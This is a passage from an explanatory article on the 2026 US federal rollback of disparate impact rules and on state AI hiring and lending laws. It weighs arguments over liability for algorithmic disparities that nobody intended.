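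The Justice Department removed disparate impact that December from its rules for recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed it from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule the same month, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended disparate impact cases in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

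Two other changes were still proposals when last reported. The housing department proposed in January to delete its rule (HUD, 2026). In October the employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths benchmark comes from those guidelines.

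Agencies can stop enforcing a law, but only Congress can repeal it. The Civil Rights Act still prohibits hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact, so applicants such as Mobley can sue. The Supreme Court allowed these claims in housing in 2015 by five votes to four, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). That ruling protects most mortgage applicants. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the new credit rule to have its biggest effects on credit cards, car loans and personal loans (*CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

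Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. The new law drops both duties (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). It keeps rules on disclosure and record-keeping, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

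Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even without intent. California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. By contrast, under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate.

### Liability for disparities that nobody intended

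The FTC argues that liability without intent exceeds its authority and effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second point has some basis, because a company that fears a lawsuit over unequal results could set a separate threshold for each race. Groups can also differ in ways that matter to the decision, so a gap in results may exist even if nobody has done anything wrong.

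Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows says the legal question is whether a test measures what the job requires. Software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and someone who has to prove intent will rarely succeed against a model, because a model has no intent. Nothing suggests, for example, that the developers of the American health tool meant to harm Black patients.

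A disparity alone was never enough to lose such a case. Under the traditional test, a company could defend a practice that served a real need, and it lost only if an alternative would have served that need about as well with less disparity. A fire service could keep a strength test that most women failed if the job required that strength. Many alternatives, such as using a better label or removing an irrelevant feature, involve no rule based on race, so the FTC's objection to them is much weaker than its objection to separate thresholds.

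A rule based only on intent would also favour companies that never check for bias, since a developer who has found a disparity and not fixed it is easier to accuse of intending it. Liability for disparate impact can discourage testing too, because a plaintiff may be able to obtain a company's test results and use them in court. Legislators could reduce this deterrent by protecting companies that test their systems and fix the bias they find.

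Companies complain more fairly about uncertainty. The lender in the earlier example could adopt the model with the smaller gap at almost no cost. But if that model were one percentage point less accurate, it would make 500 more mistakes in every 50,000 loans, and the lender could not tell from the phrase "as well" whether it could refuse to use the model.
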